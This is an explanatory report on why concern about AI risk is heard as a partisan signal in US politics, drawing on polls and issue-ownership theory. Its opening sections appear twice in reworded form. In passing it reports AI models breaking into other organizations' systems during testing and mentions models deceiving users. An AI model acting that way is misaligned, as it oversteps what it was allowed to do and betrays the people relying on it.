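# Why concern about AI risk is read as a partisan signal: issue ownership in technology policy

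## The question, the parties and the basic terms

AI-risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause very large harm, up to loss of human control or human extinction, and that this calls for action now. In the United States, people often assume that someone who voices this view is a Democrat and that someone who scoffs at it is a Republican. Political scientists use the theory of issue ownership to explain how the public comes to see an issue as belonging to one party. AI doesn't fit the theory neatly, because Democratic and Republican voters have often given similar answers in polls.

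In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Yet on September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump, a Republican, wrote on the social network Truth Social that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. If Republicans worry as much as Democrats do, hearing someone worry about AI should not help a listener guess that person's party, but listeners seem to think it helps a good deal.

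### What AI-risk concern is, and who voices it

The best-known short expression of concern about AI risk is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on May 30, 2023, by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The fears take roughly two forms, which the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga described in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026): an AI improves itself until it controls people, or a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to do enormous damage, such as by creating a deadly disease. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, which gave people who fear loss of control a concrete, though fairly small, case to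 cite.

Researchers have long voiced concern about AI risk. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, head the list of scientists in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

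The heads of companies that build AI also voice concern about its risks. Two days before Trump's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk was a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, so his support counts against describing the concern as a Democratic one.

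The remaining group is campaigners, such as the Center for AI Safety, which gathers signatures to make worry about AI risk easier to voice in public. The names it displays are too varied to look like one party's supporters. They include one member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, and the climate activist Bill McKibben, but also Bill Gates and researchers from Chinese and Russian institutions.

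Many people reject the concern, and their reasons need not be partisan either. Some doubt the motives of those who raise it. Berkowitz noted, for example, that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. Others doubt the forecasts. Experts disagree about how or when AI might cause a catastrophe, and Veiga said that no one knows how reasonable the fears are.

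AI-risk concern is also easy to confuse with other worries about AI, such as that it will take jobs, harm children, treat some groups unfairly, or bring a noisy data center (a warehouse of computers that uses a lot of electricity) to the edge of town. These are different beliefs that call for different remedies, and a person can hold any of them without the others. For example, a parent can want chatbots kept away from teenagers but think talk of extinction is silly.

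Polls often mix concern about catastrophe with other worries about AI. Pew's question about "daily life" does not mention catastrophe, so a respondent thinking of layoffs would answer "concerned" as readily as one thinking of rogue machines. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited in June 2026, and it also describes rising worry about job loss. The opening puzzle therefore rests on a number that measures something broader than concern about AI risk.

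It survives a better question, though. In April 2025 political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked about several worries separately. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that 65% of Americans expected AI to spread more false information and only 22% expected it to improve the economy. On whether AI would threaten the future of humanity, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes. That is a difference, but a modest one, and a majority of each party is on the same side of it. (Agreeing that AI threatens humanity still falls short of AI-risk concern as defined above, since a person can believe it and want nothing done. On strict government regulation, the same poll found 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favor.)

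### The American setting

Democrats and Republicans hold nearly all the offices in the United States for which candidates run under a party label, so someone guessing a stranger's politics is in effect choosing between two answers.

Each party usually chooses its candidates in a primary, an election held some months before the general election. In many states, only voters registered with the party can take part. In a district where one party always wins, the primary effectively decides who takes the seat, so a legislator there has more to fear from a rival in the same party, or from a party leader who backs that rival, than from the other party. This is one reason a president's posts can influence lawmakers who privately disagree.

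Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. When this election falls halfway through a president's four-year term, it is called a midterm, and voters commonly treat it as a verdict on the president. Trump's posts came seven weeks before the midterms of November 3, 2026.

The federal government and the fifty states share power over technology. Where Congress has passed no law, states can usually write their own. A president can issue an executive order, but that is mainly an instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Congress can go further through **preemption**, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress set one national standard for testing AI models and barred the states from adding to it, a stricter California law would lose its force. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried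 something close to this, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws tied to $500 million in federal funding. According to Eichen and colleagues, seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

A **super PAC** (political action committee) is a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Investors in AI companies could fund a super PAC to run television advertisements against a state legislator who wrote a safety law, as long as the group did not plan them with the legislator's opponent.

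### The vocabulary of issue ownership

Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996), the best-known statement of the theory, argued that candidates stress the problems their party has a reputation for handling well. Later researchers added that voters can link a party to an issue even when it has no such reputation. *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, 2012) measured that link separately in Belgium and found that it affected votes independently. *The conceptualisation and measurement of issue ownership* (2015) covers both ideas by defining issue ownership as the public's view that some parties are more able to deal with an issue, or more attentive to it.

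The examples in the table are invented, and leave the parties unnamed on purpose.

| Term | Meaning | Example from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Issue ownership | A lasting public reputation of one party as the one that handles an issue better or cares about it more | For twenty years, most voters name the same party when pollsters ask who would do more for online privacy |
| Competence ownership | The part of issue ownership that lies in a reputation for handling the issue better | Voters expect one party to run a rural broadband program well |
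| Associative ownership | The part that lies in coming to mind when someone names the issue, whether or not voters think the party competent | The words "electric cars" bring one party to mind, even for drivers who think its subsidies were a waste |
| Salience | How much weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote | A voter dislikes facial recognition but votes on grocery prices |
| Selective emphasis | A party's practice of talking about issues on which voters trust it and keeping quiet about the rest | A party with a good name on defense talks about military drones and skips data privacy |
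| Issue trespassing | Campaigning on an issue that the other party owns | A candidate from the party with the weaker name on privacy promises to rein in data brokers |
| Valence issue | An issue on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome, so parties compete over who can deliver it | Keeping hackers out of the power grid |
| Position issue | An issue on which voters want different outcomes, so parties compete by taking sides | Whether to build more nuclear power plants |
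| Wedge issue | An issue that divides a party's own supporters and that its opponent can use to split them | A data center that a party's business donors want and its rural voters do not |
| Party cue | Information about where a party or its leader stands, which supporters use to form their own view | A voter with no opinion on driverless trucks hears the party's leader praise them, and comes to like the idea |

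AI risk has features of both valence and position issues. Avoiding human extinction is a shared goal, so at the level of outcomes AI risk looks like a valence issue, and the parties ought to compete over who would keep people safer. Whether to slow the companies down is a position issue, since some voters want faster progress and some want less of it. A politician who calls the danger a hoax neither offers better protection nor takes a side on how much is needed, because on that view there is nothing to protect against.

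AI could also be a wedge issue for Republicans, since 54% of them said in the Massachusetts poll that they wanted strict regulation, which their president opposed. That depends on salience, which a question about worry does not measure, because people can fear AI and still vote on other issues.

### What "AI risk is partisan" can mean

The phrase runs together three claims, and most arguments about it go wrong by taking evidence for one as evidence for another.

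One is that *voters differ*. The **partisan gap** is the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans wanted a ban on facial recognition, the gap would be 30 points. On AI, the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. It was 1 point in Pew's June 2025 survey and 7 points on the Massachusetts question about humanity's future. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a gap of 24 points in a poll from September 18 to 21, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI risks very serious. These figures do not form a trend, because the three pollsters asked different things. YouGov's question measures strong worry, while Pew's measures any worry that outweighs excitement. The figures therefore can't show whether Trump's posts,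 which came days before the YouGov poll, widened the gap.

Another claim is that *politicians differ*. The evidence from votes, bills and public statements is mixed. After the September posts, Stan reported, Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. A year earlier, nearly every senator of both parties had voted to let the states keep regulating AI. Politicians can agree on some parts of a subject while dividing on others, and can divide over time on something they once agreed on.

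The last claim is that *listeners expect a difference*. A **partisan signal** is a statement or behavior from which people infer someone's party. For example, people may assume they know how a neighbor votes when the neighbor installs solar panels. The claim about listeners concerns what people believe about other people, so an ordinary opinion poll cannot test it. A researcher would have to show respondents a statement about AI and ask them to guess the speaker's party. Even badly wrong guesses could matter, because a Republican who worries about AI may keep quiet if friends would hear the worry as disloyalty.

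Any of the three can hold without the others. Listeners might expect voters to differ widely because they have heard politicians quarrel, even when the voters agree. I think the puzzle at the start looks like this, though the evidence so far only makes that plausible.

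## The question, the parties and the basic terms

AI-risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause very large harm, up to loss of human control or human extinction, and that this calls for action now. In the United States, people often guess that someone who voices this view is a Democrat and that someone who scoffs at it is a Republican. Issue ownership is a political science theory about how the public comes to associate a subject with one party. AI is an awkward case for the theory because Democratic and Republican voters have often given pollsters similar answers about it.

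In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited. Yet on September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump, a Republican, wrote on the social network Truth Social that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. People seem to think that hearing someone worry about AI tells them a good deal about that person's party, though it should tell them nothing if Republicans worry as much as Democrats do.

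### What AI-risk concern is, and who voices it

The best-known short statement of concern about AI risk is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, released it on May 30, 2023. People's fears take roughly two forms, which the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga described in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). One is that an AI improves itself until it controls people, and the other is that a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to do enormous damage, for instance by creating a deadly disease. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, which gave people who fear loss of control a concrete,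 if limited, case to cite.

Researchers have voiced concern about AI risk since at least 1951, when the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, are the first signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in September 2026 saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

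The heads of companies that build AI also voice this concern. Two days before Trump's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk was a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, which counts against describing the concern as a Democratic one.

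Campaigners are also involved. The Center for AI Safety, for example, gathered its signatures partly to make concern about AI risk easier to voice in public. The names it displays include one member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, and the climate activist Bill McKibben, but also Bill Gates and researchers from Chinese and Russian institutions, so the list doesn't look like one party's supporters.

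Many people reject the concern, and their reasons need not be partisan either. Some doubt the motives of those who raise it. Berkowitz noted, for example, that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. Others doubt the forecasts. Experts disagree about how or when AI might cause a catastrophe, and Veiga said that no one knows how reasonable the fears are.

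AI-risk concern is also easy to confuse with other worries about AI, including fears that it will take jobs, harm children, treat some groups unfairly, or bring a noisy data center (a warehouse of computers that uses a lot of electricity) to the edge of town. These worries call for different remedies, and a person can hold one without the others. For example, a parent who wants to keep chatbots away from teenagers may think talk of extinction is silly, and a researcher who worries about losing control of AI may welcome the data center.

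Polls often mix concern about AI risk with other worries about AI. Pew's question about "daily life" does not mention catastrophe, so a respondent worried about layoffs would answer "concerned" as readily as one worried about rogue machines. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited in June 2026, and it also described rising worry about job loss. The near-tie between the parties therefore comes from a question much broader than AI-risk concern.

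The puzzle survives a better question, though. In April 2025 political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked about several worries separately. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that 65% of Americans expected AI to increase the spread of false information and only 22% expected it to improve the economy. On whether AI would threaten the future of humanity, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said yes. That is a difference, but a modest one, and a majority of each party is on the same side of it. (Agreeing that AI threatens humanity still falls short of AI-risk concern in the full sense, since a person can believe it and want nothing done. On strict government regulation, the same poll found 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favor.)

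### The American setting

Democrats and Republicans hold nearly all the offices in the United States for which candidates run under a party label, so someone guessing a stranger's politics is, in effect, choosing between two answers.

Candidates usually win their party's place on the ballot in a primary, an election held some months before the general election. In many states, only voters registered with the party can take part. In a district where one party always wins, the primary effectively decides the seat, so a legislator has more to fear from a rival in the same party, or from a party leader who backs that rival, than from the other party. This is one reason a president's posts can influence lawmakers who privately disagree with them.

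Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. A midterm election is one held halfway through a president's four-year term, and voters commonly treat it as a verdict on the president. Trump's posts came seven weeks before the midterms of November 3, 2026.

The federal government and the fifty states share power over technology. Where Congress has passed no law, states can usually write their own. A president's executive order mainly instructs federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Congress can go further through *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress set one national standard for testing AI models and barred the states from adding to it, a stricter California law would no longer apply. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried something similar, a ten-year moratorium on state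 AI laws tied to $500 million in federal funding. According to Eichen and colleagues, seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A *super PAC* (PAC stands for "political action committee") is a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Investors in AI companies could pay a super PAC to run television advertisements against a state legislator who wrote a safety law, as long as the group did not plan the advertisements with the legislator's opponent.

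### The vocabulary of issue ownership

Petrocik (1996) gave the theory its best-known form in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, arguing that candidates stress the problems their party has a reputation for handling well. Voters can also associate a party with an issue without thinking the party handles it well. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, measured that association separately in Belgium and found that it had its own effect on how people voted. *The conceptualisation and measurement of issue ownership* (2015) covers both ideas by defining issue ownership as the public's view that some parties are more able to deal with an issue or more attentive to it.

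The examples below are hypothetical and name no party.

| Term | Meaning | Example from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Issue ownership | A lasting public reputation of one party as the one that handles an issue better or cares about it more | For twenty years, most voters name the same party when pollsters ask who would do more for online privacy |
| Competence ownership | The part of issue ownership that lies in a reputation for handling the issue better | Voters expect one party to run a rural broadband program well |
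| Associative ownership | The part that lies in coming to mind when someone names the issue, whether or not voters think the party competent | The words "electric cars" bring one party to mind, even for drivers who think its subsidies were a waste |
| Salience | How much weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote | A voter dislikes facial recognition but votes on grocery prices |
| Selective emphasis | A party's practice of talking about issues on which voters trust it and keeping quiet about the rest | A party with a good name on defense talks about military drones and skips data privacy |
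| Issue trespassing | Campaigning on an issue that the other party owns | A candidate from the party with the weaker name on privacy promises to rein in data brokers |
| Valence issue | An issue on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome, so parties compete over who can deliver it | Keeping hackers out of the power grid |
| Position issue | An issue on which voters want different outcomes, so parties compete by taking sides | Whether to build more nuclear power plants |
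| Wedge issue | An issue that divides a party's own supporters and that its opponent can use to split them | A data center that a party's business donors want and its rural voters do not |
| Party cue | Information about where a party or its leader stands, which supporters use to form their own view | A voter with no opinion on driverless trucks hears the party's leader praise them, and comes to like the idea |

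AI risk falls into more than one category. Preventing human extinction looks like a valence issue because the parties share that goal, so they ought to compete over who would keep people safer. Whether to slow the companies down is a position issue, since some voters want faster progress and others want slower progress. Calling the danger a hoax fits neither category. A politician who does so denies that there is anything to protect against, and therefore doesn't offer better protection or take a side on how much is needed.

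AI could also become a wedge issue for Republicans, because 54% of them told the Massachusetts pollsters they wanted strict regulation while their president's administration opposed it. Whether it does depends on salience, meaning how much the issue affects people's votes. A question about worry doesn't measure salience, since people can fear something and still vote on other issues.

### What "AI risk is partisan" can mean

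The phrase runs together three claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

One is that *voters differ* by party. This is measured here by the *partisan gap*, the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans wanted a ban on facial recognition, the gap would be 30 points. On AI, the gap was 1 point in Pew's June 2025 survey and 7 points on the Massachusetts question about humanity's future. It was 24 points in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from September 18 to 21, 2026, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI risks very serious. These figures do not form a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. YouGov's figure counts only people who see "very serious" risks, while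 Pew's counts anyone whose worry outweighs their excitement. The YouGov poll came days after Trump's posts, but these figures can't show whether the posts widened the gap.

Another claim is that *politicians differ*. Votes, bills and public statements give mixed evidence for this, because politicians can divide on one part of a subject and agree on another. Stan reported that after the September posts, Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, backed Trump while Democrats called on Congress to act. The year before, nearly every senator of both parties had voted to let the states go on regulating AI without penalty.

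A separate claim is that *listeners expect a difference* between the parties. A *partisan signal* is a statement or behavior from which listeners infer a person's party. For example, people may assume they know how a neighbor votes when they see solar panels on the roof. An ordinary opinion poll cannot test what people believe about others in this way. A researcher would have to show respondents a statement about AI and ask them to guess the speaker's party. Even badly wrong guesses could matter, because a Republican who worries about AI may keep quiet if friends would hear the worry as disloyalty.

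Any of these can be true without the others. Listeners might expect wide differences among voters because they have heard politicians quarrel, even if the voters mostly agree. That would explain how Pew's figures are compatible with Trump's posts, but testing it requires evidence about listeners' guesses, which neither source provides.

None of this settles which party voters trust to handle AI, which is what issue ownership means. Anderson and Bishop reported from a March 2025 survey that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The question was about the country, not a party, and a Republican president had recently taken office, so Republicans had a reason to express more trust. When asked about the European Union, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans said they trusted it.

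### Which technologies to compare

Some technologies became party markers in the United States, while others with equally alarmed critics did not. Studying only the first group would make that outcome seem inevitable, so this report's cases include both.

After the theory of issue ownership and of how listeners infer a speaker's party, the report turns to climate change, the clearest example of a scientific warning that became a party position. Trump put fears about AI in the same class. The report then compares Covid-19 vaccines with genetically modified food, because both set off disputes about the safety of something people put into their bodies, but only the vaccines divided the parties. State AI laws from 2019 to 2022 show how legislators voted before most voters had used a chatbot. The next sections cover the years in which national politicians took up AI, through federal policy from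 2023 onward, the September posts, the polls and the midterms. Britain comes last because it has the same technology but different parties. If worry about AI belonged naturally to the left, Conservative governments there should have shown little interest in it.

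## Issue ownership: why parties stress some issues and avoid others

Candidates can win votes by changing people's minds about an issue or by getting them to think about a different one. The theory of issue ownership began as an explanation of why parties so often prefer the second approach.

### Changing the subject instead of arguing

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs described elections as contests over position. In the simplest version, voters' views lie on a line from left to right, each voter picks the nearest party, and parties move to the positions that win the most votes. The political scientist Donald Stokes objected in 1963 that on valence issues, such as crime, parties can take only one position. Much of the research on issue ownership goes back to this objection, according to *Issue Ownership* (van der Brug, 2017).

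Researchers who read party platforms found that parties seldom contradict each other directly, which Downs's model also does not explain. In *Party competition*, Budge and Farlie (1983) asked whether parties compete by "selective emphasis or direct confrontation" and favored emphasis. On their account, a party sticks to the subjects on which voters trust it, hoping voters will have those subjects in mind when they vote. For example, a party with a weak reputation on health care might answer its rival's hospital plan with a speech about taxes.

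The Comparative Manifesto Project, which began in 1979, measures how much parties stress each issue. Its researchers split election platforms into sentence-length statements, assign each statement to one of 56 themes, and count the statements in each theme. Budge and Farlie found that they could predict election results fairly well from the themes that dominated the news.

Petrocik brought the theory to American presidential elections and put more weight on competence. He thought a party earns its reputation for handling a problem through a record of attention to it, which convinces voters that the party means to act. He compared news reports, voters' own lists of important problems, and votes in the elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stressed different problems, and election results followed the problems voters named. Those concerns also affected individual votes after he accounted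 for the usual predictors.

He proposed priming as the mechanism. A campaign can change a person's vote without changing their opinions, by changing which opinions come to mind. Someone who trusts Republicans on crime and Democrats on schools may vote for either party, depending on whether the last month's news was about crime or schools.

American voters now trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and keeping taxes low, according to Warner, in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions* (2026). (The section on the 2026 midterms covers how voters rate the parties on AI.)

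### What voters credit a party with

Petrocik thought that part of a party's reputation comes from events. When a war goes badly or unemployment rises, the party out of power gets what he called a "lease" on the issue, meaning that voters prefer it for a while because they blame its rival. A more lasting part comes from the party's constituency, the social groups that support it. Voters who know that a party depends on the votes of poor people will expect it to look after welfare. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no obvious constituency, because a catastrophe would affect everybody. Workers who expect AI to replace them could more easily become a constituency.

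Perceived competence is only part of what links a party to an issue. Around the time of Belgium's 2009 elections, Walgrave and colleagues asked 6,624 members of a Flemish web panel how suitable each party was to deal with an issue. They also asked which party came to mind when respondents thought of the issue, noting that it need not be one whose position they liked. On the environment, 95% thought of the Greens, but only 59% rated the Greens most suitable (including ties), and 35% gave the Liberals a top rating.

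Respondents' ratings of a party's competence on an issue tracked how much they liked its ideas in general, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. For association the correlation was only 0.05, so people who disliked the Greens thought of them about as readily as people who liked them. Associative ownership is therefore more useful to a listener trying to guess a speaker's party. It affected votes only among people who considered the issue important, and it changed their probability of voting for a party by at most a few percentage points.

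Voters who say that a party handles an issue better might mean that they like its policies, that conditions improve when it governs, or that it cares more about the issue. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Egan tested all three explanations using four decades of American polls. He rejected the policy explanation because voters often disagree with the party they trust. For example, the typical voter was closer to the Republicans on jobs policy, although Democrats owned the issue. In the chapter *Ruling Out the Policy and Performance Hypotheses*, he compared ownership with crime rates, air quality, taxes and health outcomes, and found that on most issues conditions did no better when the party that owned the issue held power.

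Egan found evidence that issue ownership reflects the parties' priorities. Each party's supporters, from leaders to ordinary voters, ranked the issues it owns above others, and each party passed major laws and spent money on those issues once in office. So when survey respondents say which party is "better able to handle" an issue, they seem mostly to be judging which party tries harder. If Egan is right, a party could come to own AI safety without having a good plan for it. Ownership might even make the plan worse, because he also found that lawmakers respond less to public opinion on the issues their party owns, where its activists are most rigid.

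Egan's rejection of performance as an explanation may be too strong outside the United States. *How parties can shape their competence reputations* (Stiers and Dassonneville, 2024) combined data on 130 parties in 108 elections and 18 countries. It also found that parties build a reputation mainly by stressing an issue, and that opposition parties have the most to gain from doing so. But governing parties had better reputations when the economy did well, too. In a separate experiment where people judged made-up party profiles, the effect of emphasis held up, but the evidence on performance was only suggestive.

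Researchers also disagree about how long ownership lasts. Egan found that the parties mostly own the same issues today as in the 1970s. Green and Jennings (2017), in *Three Concepts of Issue Competence*, drew on 10,920 poll questions from five countries and found frequent losses and gains of ownership in the United States, Britain and Germany, though not in Australia. Running the government well was the Republicans' best issue in 1976–1980 and their eleventh best in 2008–2012. Defense fell from first to eighth after the Iraq war.

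Much of this disagreement comes from how each side measures ownership. Egan asked which party voters prefer on an issue. Green and Jennings ranked each party's issues against one another, and counted a loss when an issue dropped at least two places, fell out of the party's top third, and stayed out for two election cycles. A party can therefore lose an issue by their standard and still lead its rival on it.

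They found that when a party mishandles an issue and loses voters' trust on it, a rival seldom gains that trust. The clearest exception is British employment policy, which was a Labour strength around 1980 and a Conservative one a few years later. If Republicans lost voters' trust on AI, Democrats would not automatically gain it.

### When speaking pays and when silence does

How much a party gains by stressing an issue depends partly on the size of its lead on that issue. Suppose 1,000 voters would otherwise split evenly between two parties, and a campaign about online privacy persuades another 100 of them to decide their vote on privacy. If those 100 prefer one party on privacy by 55 to 45, its overall margin would grow by 10 votes, or 1 percentage point. If they prefer it by 51 to 49, its margin would grow by 2 votes, or 0.2 points.

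In general, the change in a party's margin is

$$\Delta M = \Delta s\,(L - L_0) - c$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the rise in the share of voters who weigh the issue, $L$ is the party's lead among them on that issue, $L_0$ is the lead it would have had among the same people anyway, and $c$ is what the party loses by speaking. In the example, $L_0$ was zero. If those 100 people already favored the party by 10 points for other reasons, getting them to think about privacy would gain the party nothing.

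The party can easily lose more than it gains. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 voters belong to a faction of the party that hates privacy rules, and 4 of them stay home in protest. The party loses 0.4 points, or 0.8 if those 4 vote for the rival instead. Suppose technology companies also stop donating, and the party loses another 0.3 points because it can buy less advertising.

| Party's lead on the issue | Change in margin before costs | After the faction's protest | After donors leave as well |
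|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 4 points | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 points | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| −6 points | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

With both costs, the party needs a lead of more than 7 points before it should say anything. Parties rarely have a lead that large on a new technology, because few voters have heard either party discuss it. But the companies that would pay for new rules know from the start that they would. So parties have good reason to stay quiet about a new technology even when many voters worry about it.

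Politicians long remember what happened to someone who crossed a faction. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, agreed to a deficit deal that included tax increases, and conservatives later blamed it for his defeat in 1992. They may have been wrong, since a president can lose for many reasons, but the party acted on their explanation. Egan notes that, as of 2012, no Republican in Congress had voted for a broad tax increase since the deal.

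Ideology restricts parties too. Budge objected to models in which a party can say anything to win votes, because parties grow out of particular social divisions and keep the commitments they formed there. A party founded to defend business owners can't credibly campaign for a cap on profits, even if the cap is popular.

### Ignoring, adopting or opposing a new issue

The political scientist Bonnie Meguid studied how large parties in Western Europe responded to small parties built around one issue, such as Greens and anti-immigration parties. A large party can ignore the issue, which suggests to voters that it doesn't matter much. It can adopt a position close to the small party's, which draws attention to the issue but also gives voters who care about it a bigger party to vote for, and the bigger party may end up owning the issue. Or it can oppose the small party, which also draws attention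 to the issue and strengthens the small party's ownership of it.

It makes sense for a party to oppose a newcomer that takes votes from a rival. In France in the 1980s, the Socialists attacked the anti-immigration National Front, which was drawing support away from the mainstream right. The more the Socialists talked about the National Front, the more they hurt their main rival.

Van der Brug points out that a new Green party can gain by stressing the environment even if 90% of voters disagree with its position, because it is competing for the other 10%.

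The Pirate parties of Sweden and Germany tried this with technology. Activists founded the Swedish party in January 2006 to loosen copyright law and protect privacy online, and it won 0.6% of the vote in that year's general election. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four men to prison over The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, and thousands of people joined the party within days. It won 7.1% in the European Parliament election that June. In the 2010 general election, when the large parties argued mainly about jobs, taxes and welfare, it fell below 1%. This is roughly what Meguid would expect when large parties ignore an issue, although voters also tend to take more chances in European elections, where less is at stake.

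German parties first opposed the Pirate Party's position on blocking websites and then adopted it. In June 2009 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats passed a law to block websites that carried images of child abuse. Opponents called it the beginning of internet censorship, and the Pirate Party won 2% in the federal election that September. The new government then agreed not to apply the law, and parliament repealed it in 2011.

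The Pirates won 8.9% in Berlin's state election in September 2011 and entered three more state parliaments the next year, although they should already have faded if adoption worked quickly. They collapsed in 2013, taking 2.2% nationally after long public infighting. That summer, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed mass surveillance of the internet, so the party's best subject was getting heavy news coverage. Germans surely associated the Pirates with the internet, but few of them seem to have trusted the party to do anything about it.

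In the United States a new party has little hope of winning seats, so a large party usually has three choices when its main rival takes up a new issue. If it ignores the issue, many voters may never hear of a dispute. If it adopts the rival's position, the two can compete over who is more serious about the issue. If it opposes the rival, voters hear about the issue often, and each time they hear that the parties are on opposite sides. Opposition is therefore most likely to make a new worry partisan, even if neither party's voters felt strongly at the start.

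### How agreement about safety becomes a dispute about remedies

Van der Brug argues that whether people agree on a goal depends on how abstractly it is stated, which may be why safety looks like a valence issue. In 2003, most Americans and Britons favored peace and democracy but disagreed about invading Iraq. Left and right both want less crime, but the left leans toward prevention through social work and the right toward harsher punishment. Even the researchers who devised the theory of selective emphasis found that many of their themes needed separate entries for opposing positions, such as support for and opposition to the military.

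The same thing happens to AI safety once a party names a remedy. Voters who fully share the goal can still think the remedy isn't worth its drawbacks. If the party proposes that companies must pass a government test before releasing a powerful model, somebody has to pay for the tests, products reach customers later, and people who distrust regulators have a reason to object. If it proposes halting the training of new models for six months, the public also loses whatever good those models would have done in that time, and Chinese companies may gain an advantage.

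Regulating AI is also part of a much older argument about regulating business. Democrats have generally wanted more regulation than Republicans have, so a voter who knows nothing about AI can still have a view on whether the government should restrain the companies that build it. A purely technical remedy, such as better methods for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, would not evoke party loyalties as easily.

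Egan limits issue ownership to what he calls consensus issues, on which Americans of all ideologies share a goal and agree that the federal government should work and spend money to achieve it. On divisive issues such as abortion or guns, no stance improves a party's reputation with everyone. Federal money for AI safety research would probably be a consensus issue, but a compulsory pause would be much closer to a divisive one. A party known mainly for wanting a pause might become associated with that position without gaining a broad reputation for handling AI risk well.

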